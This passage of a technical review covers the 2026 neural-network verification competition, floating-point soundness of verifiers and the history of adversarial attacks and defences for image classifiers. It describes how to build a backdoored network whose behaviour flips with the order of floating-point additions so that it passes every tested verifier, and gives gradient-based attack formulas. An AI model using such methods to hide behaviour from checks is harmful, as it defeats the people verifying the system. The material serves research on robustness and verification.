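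No tool solved a benchmark in which one spacecraft approaches another and must obey a speed limit that depends on the distance between them. CORA's simulated runs looked stable, but the set of states it calculated grew uncontrollably. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the non-linear speed limit. They note that the set of solved problems has hardly changed since 2025, and that state-space explosion remains an issue for both the networks and the physical systems they control.

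How engineers train a controller can greatly affect how long it takes to verify. For a robot avoiding an obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a conventionally trained network, but 2.3 seconds to verify one of the same size whose training accounted for uncertainty about the robot's state.

The result also depends on how a tool models the control loop. In an inverted pendulum benchmark, four tools checked the same network against the same specification. The controller updates its output every 0.05 seconds, and three of the tools proved that it meets the specification. The fourth, immrax, can only model a controller that reacts continuously, and under that assumption it found a violation.

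## Network size and proof reliability in the 2026 verification competition

ACAS Xu was one of 30 benchmarks in VNN-COMP 2026. The others included image classifiers, text filters, models of power grids and a network with 138 million parameters (weights and added constants), so the results give a fair picture of what verifiers can prove today. Some answers were wrong, including a few from leading tools, which affects how far an engineer can rely on a proof.

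### How the competition works

The organisers list 13 tools and 3,618 instances. Each instance consists of a network, a specification and a time limit, which averages about two and a half minutes. Ladner and colleagues divide the instances into a regular track of 24 benchmarks, which at least half of the participants voted to include, and an extended track of six. All tools ran on rented machines of equal cost, and each team chose whether to use one with a graphics processor.

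A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer, whether a proof or a counterexample, loses 150 points for a wrong one, and scores zero for no answer. Guessing therefore raises a tool's expected score only if more than 93.75 per cent of its guesses are right. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, which gives a benchmark with 18 instances the same weight as one with 1,080.

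For most instances, nobody knows the correct answer in advance. When tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply a counterexample, and the organisers run the network on it. If the output violates the specification, every tool that claimed a proof loses 150 points. A false proof therefore goes unpenalised if no other tool finds a counterexample.

The tools read their specifications in a common language, VNN-LIB. Version 1.0 had no well-defined syntax, so each team wrote its own parser and the tools differed slightly in what they accepted. The version also limited what a specification could express. In one benchmark, the permitted output depends on the input, so the designers had to add connections that copy the inputs to the network's outputs. In another, the designers built sines and cosines into the network because the language lacked these functions.

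The specification language VNN-LIB 2.0, new in 2026, has a formal grammar and allows non-linear conditions, several networks in one specification, and several runs of the same network. An engineer can now require, for example, that a larger input always produce a larger output, which involves comparing two runs of the network. Every benchmark in the regular track came with a version in the new language.

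### What the tools settled

α,β-CROWN, from a team led at the University of Illinois, won the competition, as it had in 2025. It runs bound propagation and branch-and-bound search on a graphics processor, and adjusts the slopes of its linear relaxations to tighten the bounds. It scored 2,344 of 2,400 possible points in the regular track and settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances, or 94 per cent. It also settled all 245 instances in the extended track. Vibecheck came second with 2,279 points, PyRAT third with 1,814 and NeuralSAT fourth with 1,726.

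The 94 per cent figure depends on the mix of benchmarks. Almost a third of the regular instances come from safeNLP, which uses very small text classifiers, and α,β-CROWN settled every safeNLP instance. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on nine benchmarks. The previous year's figures come from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

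| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Instances in 2026 | Proved | Refuted | Settled in 2026 | Settled in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 100% | 100% |
| safeNLP (text) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 100% | 100% |
| VGG16 (images) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| MetaRoom (indoor objects) | 0.5–7.4 million | 5,376 | 100 | 93 | 6 | 99% | 99% |
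| TinyImageNet (images) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 139 | 38 | 88.5% | 87.5% |
| CORA (images) | 0.6–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | 180 | 25 | 127 | 84.4% | 85.0% |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 80.0% | 64.5% |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 80.0% | 95.6% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 61.5% | 62.5% |

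CIFAR-100 shows the clearest progress. Small differences between years mean little because the instances change each year. In safeNLP, for example, 433 specifications held in 2025 and 418 in 2026.

Settled instances include counterexamples as well as proofs, so a high share of them does not necessarily mean that the networks have the properties being checked. No tool proved any traffic-sign instance in either year. On the CORA benchmark, α,β-CROWN found five counterexamples for every proof. The share also depends on how the proposers chose the instances. For CIFAR-100, they left out the images on which a basic version of bound propagation already succeeds, so verifiers would do better on an ordinary sample of images.

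### Why parameter count is a poor guide

α,β-CROWN settled all of the VGG16 instances but only 61.5 per cent of the vision transformer instances, although VGG16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters. There are only 18 VGG16 instances, with about 20 minutes for each, compared with 100 seconds for each transformer instance. The number of image values that may change in a VGG16 instance ranges from one to all 150,528. When only one can change, the verifier just has to check a short line through the input space, however many weights the network has.

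The number of inputs that may change and the size of the change both determine how many ReLUs are undecided, meaning that they may be on or off within the region. Suppose a ReLU in the first layer receives the sum

z = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b,

and each of the d inputs may change by up to ε. Then z can change by at most ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|), and the ReLU is undecided only if z is closer to zero than this at the original input. Take weights with an average size of 0.02 and an ε of 1/255, which is one brightness level. If one input may change, z moves by about 0.00008 at most, and almost every ReLU keeps its state. If all 3,072 values of a small colour image may change, z can move by up to 0.24. Many more ReLUs are then undecided, and each may require a split.

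MetaRoom shows that a region can be very small even when it covers a whole image. Its specifications require an indoor robot's classifier to keep its answer when the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or rotates by 0.00025 degrees. A result of 99 per cent at that scale does not show that verifiers can handle the movements of a real robot.

Another benchmark, Relusplitter, changes the number of undecided ReLUs without changing the function that the network computes. It takes an existing network and rewrites it so that ReLUs with a fixed state become undecided. If a sum z always lies between 1 and 3, for example, its ReLU is always on and simply passes z. One could replace it with two ReLUs:

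z = 2 + max(0, z − 2) − max(0, 2 − z).

Splitting the ReLU doesn't change the result for any input, but both new ReLUs switch at z = 2, so a verifier that relaxes them gets looser bounds. In 2025, α,β-CROWN settled 77.7 per cent of the Relusplitter instances. In 2026, it settled every instance, but that year's set was smaller and may have been easier.

The type of layer also affects how hard a network is to verify. Transformers contain attention layers, which multiply pairs of values that both depend on the input. Transformers are therefore not piecewise linear, and fixing the state of every ReLU does not leave a linear problem. The two transformers in the benchmark correctly classify about 60 per cent of ordinary images from CIFAR-10, a data set with ten classes. They have only two or three layers, and their designers simplified them further by replacing one kind of normalisation with another.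 Even so, progress on verifying them has stalled since 2025.

Finally, engineers can train a network to be easier to verify. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six image classifiers this way and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 local robustness properties for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds. It timed out on 5 per cent of the 60,000 properties. On two CIFAR-10 networks trained for an ε (the permitted change to the input) of 2/255, the timeout rates were 6.6 and 14.3 per cent. On two trained for 8/255, the rate was 1.3 per cent, even though the permitted change was four times as large. But the second pair was less accurate on unaltered images, at 57 to 58 per cent compared with 84 to 85 per cent for the first. Kaulen then chose 60 instances for the competition, favouring slow ones, and α,β-CROWN settled 38 of them.

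### A verifier written by a coding agent, and a simple baseline

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent. They call the tool "vibe-coded", a term for software made by directing an AI agent, often without reviewing the code closely. Vibecheck settled 3,108 regular instances, 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, and gave no wrong answers. Nnenum, an older verifier from the same university, came eleventh.

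Most of Vibecheck's techniques come from earlier verifiers. Wehbe and Bak describe only one part, a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors, as "maybe new". The result therefore shows that an agent can quickly turn published methods into a competitive tool. It is weaker evidence that the tool is sound, because any verifier may contain bugs and the risk is harder to judge when people have not examined the code in detail. The best available evidence of soundness is Vibecheck's clean record on the two benchmarks, described below, that their proposers built to catch such bugs.

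SuperSimple, the baseline that omits splitting, came ninth with 665 points. Kaulen wrote it to show how much a non-expert could achieve with basic methods, and it ran without a graphics processor. It settled 1,551 regular instances (46 per cent), comprising 1,007 counterexamples, 85 per cent as many as α,β-CROWN found, and 544 proofs, only 27 per cent as many. A simple search usually finds a violation if one exists, and the leading tools are ahead mainly in proofs. SuperSimple also settled 149 of 150 instances on a malware benchmark, so that benchmark now barely distinguishes good verifiers from basic ones.

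### Wrong answers

The table lists the wrong answers in the regular track. These include reports of a violation without a valid counterexample, so not all of them are false proofs. For 2025, Kaulen and colleagues published two sets of results. In one, a counterexample counts only if the network's output violates the specification exactly. The other allows a tolerance of 0.000001.

| Tool | 2025, exact check | 2025, with tolerance | 2026 |
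|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | – | – | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | 14 |
| ACT | – | – | 10 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
| Agate | – | – | 955 |

Agate's errors come mainly from a last-minute bug that made its counterexamples invalid. SobolBox searches for violations by sampling and reports that a specification holds if it finds none, a method its developer acknowledges is unsound. NeuralSAT made 86 of its 94 errors on safeNLP. Both reports list the same version of NeuralSAT, so a stricter check on counterexamples in 2026 may account for much of the increase.

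The 2025 columns differ so much because of rounding. The organisers found that the same counterexample could produce slightly different outputs on different hardware, so an input that violated the specification on one machine might narrowly satisfy it on another. Under the exact check, such a counterexample still earned points but did not count against tools that claimed to have proved the specification. For example, SobolBox received credit for 795 proofs on safeNLP in 2025, although α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 instances and found that only 433 of the specifications held.

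NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, ranked first on CIFAR-100 in the exact check, with 190 claimed proofs for 200 instances. With the tolerance, 19 of those proofs counted as wrong and NNV fell to last place. Its developers say one of its methods gives only probabilistic guarantees. This may explain the false claims, but Kaulen and colleagues do not say which method NNV used on CIFAR-100.

The α,β-CROWN team created SoundnessBench to catch unsound verifiers by hiding counterexamples that standard search methods rarely find. In 2025, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for all 50 instances, while CORA claimed 18 proofs and NeuralSAT 12. None of these contradictions led to a penalty in the exact check. With the tolerance, CORA's total of wrong answers rose by 18 and NeuralSAT's by 12.

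The 2026 edition has 60 instances, and the property being checked appears to hold in some of them. Vibecheck gave 14 proofs and 39 counterexamples without an error. α,β-CROWN gave 14 proofs and 45 counterexamples, with one wrong answer, and NeuralSAT had eight wrong answers. One of the competing teams designed the test, which is a drawback, but the organisers can check any counterexample independently. SAT ReLU, a benchmark from another source, encodes 100 logical formulas as networks. Half of the formulas have a solution and half do not, so the correct answers are certain. Four tools, including α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, got all 100 right. All 14 of SuperSimple's wrong answers were on this benchmark.

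The organisers changed the tolerance rule for 2026. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the specification's conditions by a small amount, which can make a true specification appear false. In the previous section's example, y is at most 2 when both inputs lie between −1 and 1. If the organisers accepted inputs up to 0.0001 outside those limits, the input (1.0001, 0) would give y = 2.0002 and count as a violation of y ≤ 2. One tool could then correctly prove the specification while another produced an accepted counterexample to it.

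Under the new rule, a counterexample's input must meet the input conditions exactly. The organisers run the network on that input with fixed software versions on an ordinary processor. If the output violates the specification exactly, the counterexample refutes any claimed proof. If the output violates it only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool receives its 10 points, but the counterexample does not refute a proof. Tools can therefore earn points for contradictory answers. In a benchmark on adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN proved 34 of the 50 instances, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each found 17 counterexamples. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, at least one instance must have both a proof and a counterexample, yet no tool lost points.

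A rule of this kind cannot expose a false proof when nobody has a counterexample. ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer instances and received full marks, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. The benchmark's designers had removed nearly all instances with counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT's result on the transformers needs independent confirmation because it settled only 24.5 per cent of the CIFAR-100 instances and gave ten wrong answers elsewhere.

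### Real-number proofs and floating-point networks

Even a verifier without bugs usually proves something about an idealised network that computes with real numbers. Deployed networks use floating-point numbers, which have limited precision. Single precision, a common format, stores 24 significant binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴ (16,777,216) but not 2²⁴ + 1, which the computer normally rounds to 2²⁴.

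Rounding makes the result depend on the order of the additions. Consider the sum

s = 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴.

With real numbers, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 1. In single precision, a computer that adds from left to right rounds 2²⁴ + 1 to 2²⁴ and gets 0. If it subtracts 2²⁴ before adding 1, it gets 1. Graphics processors split long sums among many parallel units and can combine the parts in varying order, so the same network can produce different outputs for the same input.

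Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, therefore distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the output of the real-number network. It is practically sound if they contain every output that the deployed network might produce. If r(x) is the set of possible outputs for an input x, written as margins between the correct class and the others, a practically sound proof of local robustness must show that

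z ≥ 0 for every z in r(x′) and every representable x′ within ε of x.

Even if a verifier rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up, the deployed network's output can fall outside those limits. If the verifier subtracts 2²⁴ first when calculating the sum s, it needs no rounding, and both limits are exactly 1. This is correct for the real-number network, but a deployed network that adds from left to right outputs 0. If the verifier had used that order too, its limits would have been 0 and 2, which contain both values. Szász and colleagues prove that this kind of interval calculation can safely bound a deployed sum if the verifier knows an order that gives the smallest or largest result. There are more than 34 million ways to order the additions in a sum of ten numbers, and a neuron may add thousands.

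An attacker can use such a sum as a switch. Suppose that m(x) is the margin by which a network prefers the correct class, and that the attacker changes it to

m(x) − C·max(0, 1 − s),

with a large constant C. In a real-number analysis, s is 1, the added term is zero and the network behaves normally. On a machine where s comes out as 0, the term subtracts C and the network gives the wrong class for almost every input. A few extra neurons with constant inputs are enough to compute it. Szász and colleagues built malicious networks that respond in this way to the order or precision of the calculations. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable.

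The attack shows that a proof about the real-number network guarantees nothing about a deployed network from an untrusted source. The attacker must be able to alter the network and know enough about the machine that will run it. For a network that an engineer trained honestly, rounding differences are usually tiny, and a proof with a comfortable margin will probably still hold. These differences can still matter close to a decision boundary, as the disputed counterexamples of 2025 demonstrate. Szász and colleagues also mention a separate study that produced adversarial examples by changing only the order of operations.

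### Remedies and their cost

A verifier can allow for rounding in whatever order the additions happen. A standard result of numerical analysis states that the error in a sum of n products t₁, …, t_n is at most about

n·u·(|t₁| + … + |t_n|),

where u is the largest relative error of a single rounding, 2⁻²⁴ in single precision. For the sum s, this allows an error of about 6 in either direction, so a verifier that used it would not overlook the switch. For a neuron with 3,072 inputs, the allowance is about 0.02 per cent of the total size of the terms. That is small, but later layers can magnify it, and a verifier that has to assume larger errors will prove less. If the network performs its additions in a common 16-bit format, with a u of 2⁻¹¹, the allowance is larger than the terms themselves and the bound is useless.

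PyRAT's developers, at the French research institute CEA-List, claim floating-point soundness for their tool when it runs on an ordinary processor. They make no such claim for graphics processors, which they use for large networks. PyRAT settled 43 per cent of the CIFAR-100 instances in 2025, when it competed on a machine without a graphics processor, and 59.5 per cent in 2026, when it used one. The team also improved the tool in other ways, so the difference only roughly indicates how much the graphics processor helped. Floating-point soundness may also mean only that the verifier's bounds on the real-number network are correct, which would not stop the attack.

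Fixed-point arithmetic removes the dependence on order because it represents values as whole-number multiples of a small unit, and whole numbers have the same sum in any order as long as none becomes too large for the format. Szász and colleagues consider it a promising way to make verification sound in practice. Engineers would have to convert the network to this format before verifying it, and the conversion may reduce the network's accuracy.

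Software-level verification analyses the program that runs the network, including the exact rounding of each operation. The verifier translates every addition and multiplication into logic on individual bits. Multiplying two single-precision numbers involves 24 × 24 = 576 products of bits, before the additions and rounding. One run of an ACAS Xu network takes about 13,000 multiplications, or about 7.5 million bit products, and the networks in the image benchmarks are much larger. This method suits small controllers better than image classifiers. Its results also depend on the compiler and hardware following the same rules as the analysis.

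A verifier can also produce a certificate, a record of its proof that a separate program can check. For branch and bound, the certificate lists the cases and gives a short calculation for each. In the previous section's example, when both ReLUs are on, y equals 2x₁. Multiplying the input condition x₁ ≤ 1 by 2 gives y ≤ 2, which rules out a violation of y ≤ 2.5. A checker can repeat such steps with exact fractions. It can also be short enough for researchers to prove it correct in a proof assistant, a program that verifies every step of a mathematical argument.

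Certificates would make a proof as easy to check independently as a counterexample is now, which would be particularly useful for a tool like Vibecheck. VNN-COMP does not yet require them, but Ladner and colleagues name this as a longer-term goal. The main drawback is size, since a certificate grows with the number of cases, and Reluplex needed about 37,000 splits per network for the first ACAS Xu property. Exact fractions are also slow to compute with. Such a certificate describes the network in exact real-number arithmetic, so it would expose a bug in the verifier but not a switch that depends on rounding.

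## Deliberate attacks on image classifiers

Networks that process images are easy targets for attacks because an attacker can change thousands of pixel values slightly without anyone noticing. Researchers have mainly studied such attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network classifies about 95 per cent of test images correctly, but its accuracy falls to zero if an attacker can change each pixel value by up to 8 on the brightness scale of 0 to 255.

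An engineer can check how well a network resists such changes by attacking it or by trying to prove local robustness. Attacks are much easier than proofs to carry out on large networks, but for years their results led researchers to trust defences that did not work.

### The first adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term "adversarial examples". They looked for the smallest change r that would make a network assign an image x to a class l of their choice:

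minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to class(x + r) = l and 0 ≤ x + r ≤ 1.

Pixel values range from 0 to 1 here, and ‖r‖₂ is the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An exact solution is hard to compute, so the team minimised a weighted sum of the size of r and the network's loss for class l. The loss measures how badly the network's output fits a label, and training reduces it.

The team tried this on AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, and got it to label unrelated photographs as ostriches. Across 64 images, the average distortion was 0.0065, less than two brightness levels.

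Random noise reduces accuracy far less than adversarial changes do. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet accuracy was still 51 per cent. A tester who added only random noise would have concluded that the network was very robust.

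Adversarial examples also transfer between networks. In the team's tests, a smaller digit classifier misclassified 20.3 per cent of the examples made for a larger one, but made no errors on images with somewhat stronger random noise. An attacker without access to the target's weights can therefore sometimes succeed by building a similar network and making adversarial examples for it.

### Gradient-based attacks

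In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy attributed the weakness mainly to the linear way in which networks combine their inputs. Suppose the weights on all 3,072 inputs of the previous section's neuron have size 0.02. An attacker can raise the neuron's sum by about 1.93 by moving every input eight brightness levels in the direction that increases the sum. If each input instead moves eight levels up or down at random, the changes mostly cancel, and the typical shift is only 0.035. The probability that random changes achieve even half of the attacker's shift is below 10⁻¹⁶⁶. In this simple model, the attacker's advantage over random changes grows with the square root of the number of inputs.

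A deep network is not linear, but its gradient shows how the loss responds to a small change in each input. The gradient-sign step moves every input by ε in the direction that increases the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

Here L is the loss, θ stands for the network's weights and added constants, and y is the correct label. The calculation is about as fast as a single training step for one image. It is less effective if the gradient changes direction within the permitted distance, so projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps of size α and recalculates the gradient each time:

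xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y))).

The projection Π replaces any value outside the permitted range with the nearest permitted value. Suppose a pixel value starts at 0.500, ε is 0.031 and α is 0.010. Three upward steps take it to 0.530. A fourth would take it to 0.540, so the projection sets it to 0.531. Attackers often repeat the search from several random starting points.

### Adversarial training

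The most successful defence uses the attack during training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed it as a min-max problem:

min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the change δ that gives the highest loss, and in the outer minimum, the engineer looks for weights that keep this worst loss low on average over the training data. In practice, the engineer uses projected gradient descent to alter each batch of training images, then updates the weights using the altered images. An attack with ten steps adds about ten forward and backward passes to every update.

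Projected gradient descent finds a point with a high loss, which may be below the maximum. A low loss under this attack therefore doesn't guarantee that no permitted change could fool the network on those images, as a low enough true maximum would. Mądry and colleagues tested the attack by starting the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses were close together, with no outliers, and they conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. They acknowledged that isolated points with a much higher loss might still exist.

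"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports that its best CIFAR-10 network classified 46 per cent of the test images correctly under the strongest attacks tested. It also reports that a network must be considerably larger to resist attacks than to classify unaltered images.

### Why a failed attack is weak evidence

Attacked accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly after an attack has tried to change the answer. For a given permitted distance,

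certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ attacked accuracy.

A better verifier can only raise the left-hand figure, and a stronger attack can only lower the right-hand figure. If an attack fails on an image, either no adversarial example exists within the permitted distance or the attack was too weak to find one.

Rounding can make a gradient-based attack fail. If an engineer multiplies all of a network's class scores by 1,000, every classification stays the same, so the network is as vulnerable as before. But the usual loss, cross-entropy, converts the scores into probabilities, and once the correct class's score leads by more than about 100, the other probabilities round to zero in single precision. The computed gradient is then also zero, so the attack never moves from its starting point.

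*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes a published CIFAR-10 network that seems much more robust than it is when tested with a weak attack. The network's accuracy was 81.30 per cent on unaltered images and 79.67 per cent under an attack that used cross-entropy. A combination of attacks reduced it to 40.22 per cent. The network's designers had reported 43.17 per cent, so they had not relied on the weak attack, but others made similar mistakes.

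### Defences that only hid the gradient

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine papers accepted that year by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Each paper claimed that its defence could withstand a white-box attacker, who knows the network, its weights and the defence. Seven of the defences relied on "obfuscated gradients", meaning that they made the gradient useless without removing the adversarial examples.

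One of the seven defences, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change in the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The team used the unchanged defence to calculate the output and a smooth approximation of the encoding to calculate the gradient. This gradient is slightly wrong, but it points in a useful direction often enough for the attack to work.

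Other defences transform the image randomly before classifying it, so the gradient for one random draw says little about the next. Here the attacker averages over many draws:

∇ₓE[f(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ₓf(tᵢ(x)),

where t₁, …, t_n are random transformations. The designers of one such defence had dismissed an attack over a larger set of transformations as "computationally impossible".

| Defence | Images | Accuracy under the designers' attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
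|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Image transformations, such as dropping and restoring pixels | ImageNet | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which replaces the image with a more typical one nearby | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly. The other two papers used forms of adversarial training, and the team could not reduce accuracy below the figures reported in either. Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training lowered accuracy under attack to 30 per cent, compared with 47 per cent for Mądry and colleagues' method. The designers had trained against a weak attack, so the network had not learned to resist a strong one.

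Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs of a hidden gradient, including a one-step attack that beats a many-step one, an attack that beats a gradient-based one without using gradients, and an attack that fails even when it can change the image without limit. Researchers soon began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn against this because some defences hide their gradients without showing the signs. Athalye and colleagues had already said that the list might not cover every case.

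### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence, with full knowledge of how it works. Almost no defence papers included one in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. Even so, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all 13 of the defences they selected from leading conferences to illustrate different ideas. The designers of 12 defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the designers of the other did not reply.

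The team needed no new techniques, and its attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. Some designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Others had maximised a loss that was a poor guide to misclassification, so even a perfect search could have missed adversarial examples. Most of the defences added no robustness, since the team's attacks could reduce accuracy to that of the same kind of network without the defence. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have worked against all 13 defences.

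### AutoAttack and the figures it changed

Croce and Hein wanted a test that researchers could apply to any defence without tuning it. AutoAttack combines four attacks. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that choose their own step size. They start with large steps and halve them when progress slows, then continue from the best point so far. One of the two uses cross-entropy and the other a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores. In its basic form, this loss is

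−(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z_y is the score of the correct class and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by 1,000 changes the numerator and the denominator equally, so the trick described above no longer works. The third attack looks for the smallest change that alters the classification. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and keeps those that help, without using gradients. AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of the four succeeds.

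Croce and Hein applied it to 49 networks from recent papers, excluding randomised defences. All but one had a lower accuracy than their designers had reported. The reduction exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. In nine further evaluations of randomised defences, accuracy fell by more than 10 points in seven. The table gives six of the CIFAR-10 results, for a permitted change of about 8/255.

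| Defence | Accuracy on unaltered images | Reported under attack | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with extra unlabelled images | 89.69% | 62.5% | 59.53% |
| Adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.04% |
| Feature scattering | 89.98% | 60.6% | 36.64% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 90.25% | 68.7% | 36.45% |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28% | 52.4% | 18.50% |
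| Restricted hidden space | 89.16% | 32.32% | 0.28% |

The errors were large enough to reverse the ranking. Adversarial interpolation had the highest reported figure of the six, but it was less robust than the 2017 method it was reported to beat by more than 20 points.

The result for k-winners-take-all, one of Tramèr and colleagues' 13 defences, depends heavily on the attack. This defence keeps only the k largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change in the image can alter which outputs are kept, so the loss changes abruptly and its gradient gives an attacker little guidance. AutoAttack's smallest-change attack failed on every image. The two gradient-based attacks reduced accuracy to 39.99 and 32.34 per cent, while Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, reduced it to 20.44 per cent. Athalye and colleagues had listed better results from an attack without gradients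 as a warning sign. A more extensive search later reduced accuracy to 7.40 per cent, according to RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack as its standard test.

Croce and Hein describe AutoAttack as a minimum test, not the strongest possible attack. RobustBench also publishes the lowest accuracy to which any known attack has reduced each network, and ranks networks by that figure. One network near the top of its CIFAR-10 list has an accuracy of 75.28 per cent under AutoAttack and 73.10 per cent under a tailored attack. For another, the figures are 71.28 and 64.20 per cent. RobustBench's maintainers agree with Tramèr and colleagues that adaptive attacks cannot be standardised, but argue that a standard test can still be accurate if the leaderboard restricts the kinds of defence it accepts.

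### Attacked accuracy in 2026

The best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench in April 2026 classified 93.68 per cent of unaltered images correctly and 73.71 per cent under attack, with a permitted change of 8/255. Its designers published it in 2024, after adversarial training with an extra 300 million synthetic images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June. Accuracy under attack has risen by about 30 percentage points since Mądry and colleagues' network, but an attacker can still make the best network misclassify more than one in five of the images it normally gets right.

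For ImageNet, the permitted change is usually 4/255. Of the 30 RobustBench networks in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), the most robust correctly classifies 78.80 per cent of unaltered images and 62.12 per cent of images under attack. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0 per cent under attack for a very large network trained on about a billion images, but the network's designers made that measurement themselves.

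Making a network robust also lowers its accuracy on ordinary images, by an amount that depends on which networks are compared. The leading robust network on CIFAR-10 is only 1.1 points less accurate than the undefended network on RobustBench, but the undefended one is much smaller and was trained without synthetic images. The gap is 5.8 points when the comparison is with the best ordinary classifier, which reaches 99.50 per cent. Bunzel compared 184 robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design and found that the robust networks were less accurate by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. About half of these comparisons used a similar design because no figure existed for the exact one. Among the exact matches on CIFAR-10, the average gap was 7.9 points.

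### Certified training

A better attack could further lower all these accuracies measured under attack, but it cannot lower a certified accuracy if the verifier is sound. The complete verifiers in the previous section work poorly on many large networks, but certified training makes a network easier to verify.

One version uses bound propagation during training. If the inputs to a layer lie within a distance r of a centre c, with a separate range for each input, then the sums lie within r′ of c′, where

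c′ = Wc + b and r′ = |W|r.

Here |W| is the matrix W with every weight replaced by its absolute value. The training program repeats this for every layer and obtains a range for each class score. It then calculates the loss for the worst combination, with the correct class at the bottom of its range and every other class at the top. The true worst loss cannot exceed this value. Unlike adversarial training, which may underestimate the worst loss, certified training overestimates it. Reducing this overestimate forces the network to learn weights that keep the ranges narrow.

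Certified training works very well on MNIST, where it produced the network that best resisted AutoAttack among the nine Croce and Hein tested with a permitted change of 0.3. The same training method gives much poorer results on CIFAR-10. The table compares the two certified-trained networks, one for each dataset, with the leading adversarially trained ones, for which the sources give no certified accuracy.

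| Training | Images and permitted change | Unaltered | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | MNIST, 0.3 | 98.38% | 93.96% | 93.32% |
| Certified | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 44.73% | 32.64% | 32.24% |
| Adversarial | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | – |
| Adversarial | ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | – |

The certified CIFAR-10 network's true robust accuracy must lie between 32.24 and 32.64 per cent, but the network misclassifies more than half of all unaltered images. The best adversarially trained network scores 41 points higher under attack. Nobody can prove that this lead is genuine, but much of it probably is, because AutoAttack reduced the figures for plain adversarial training by only a few points.

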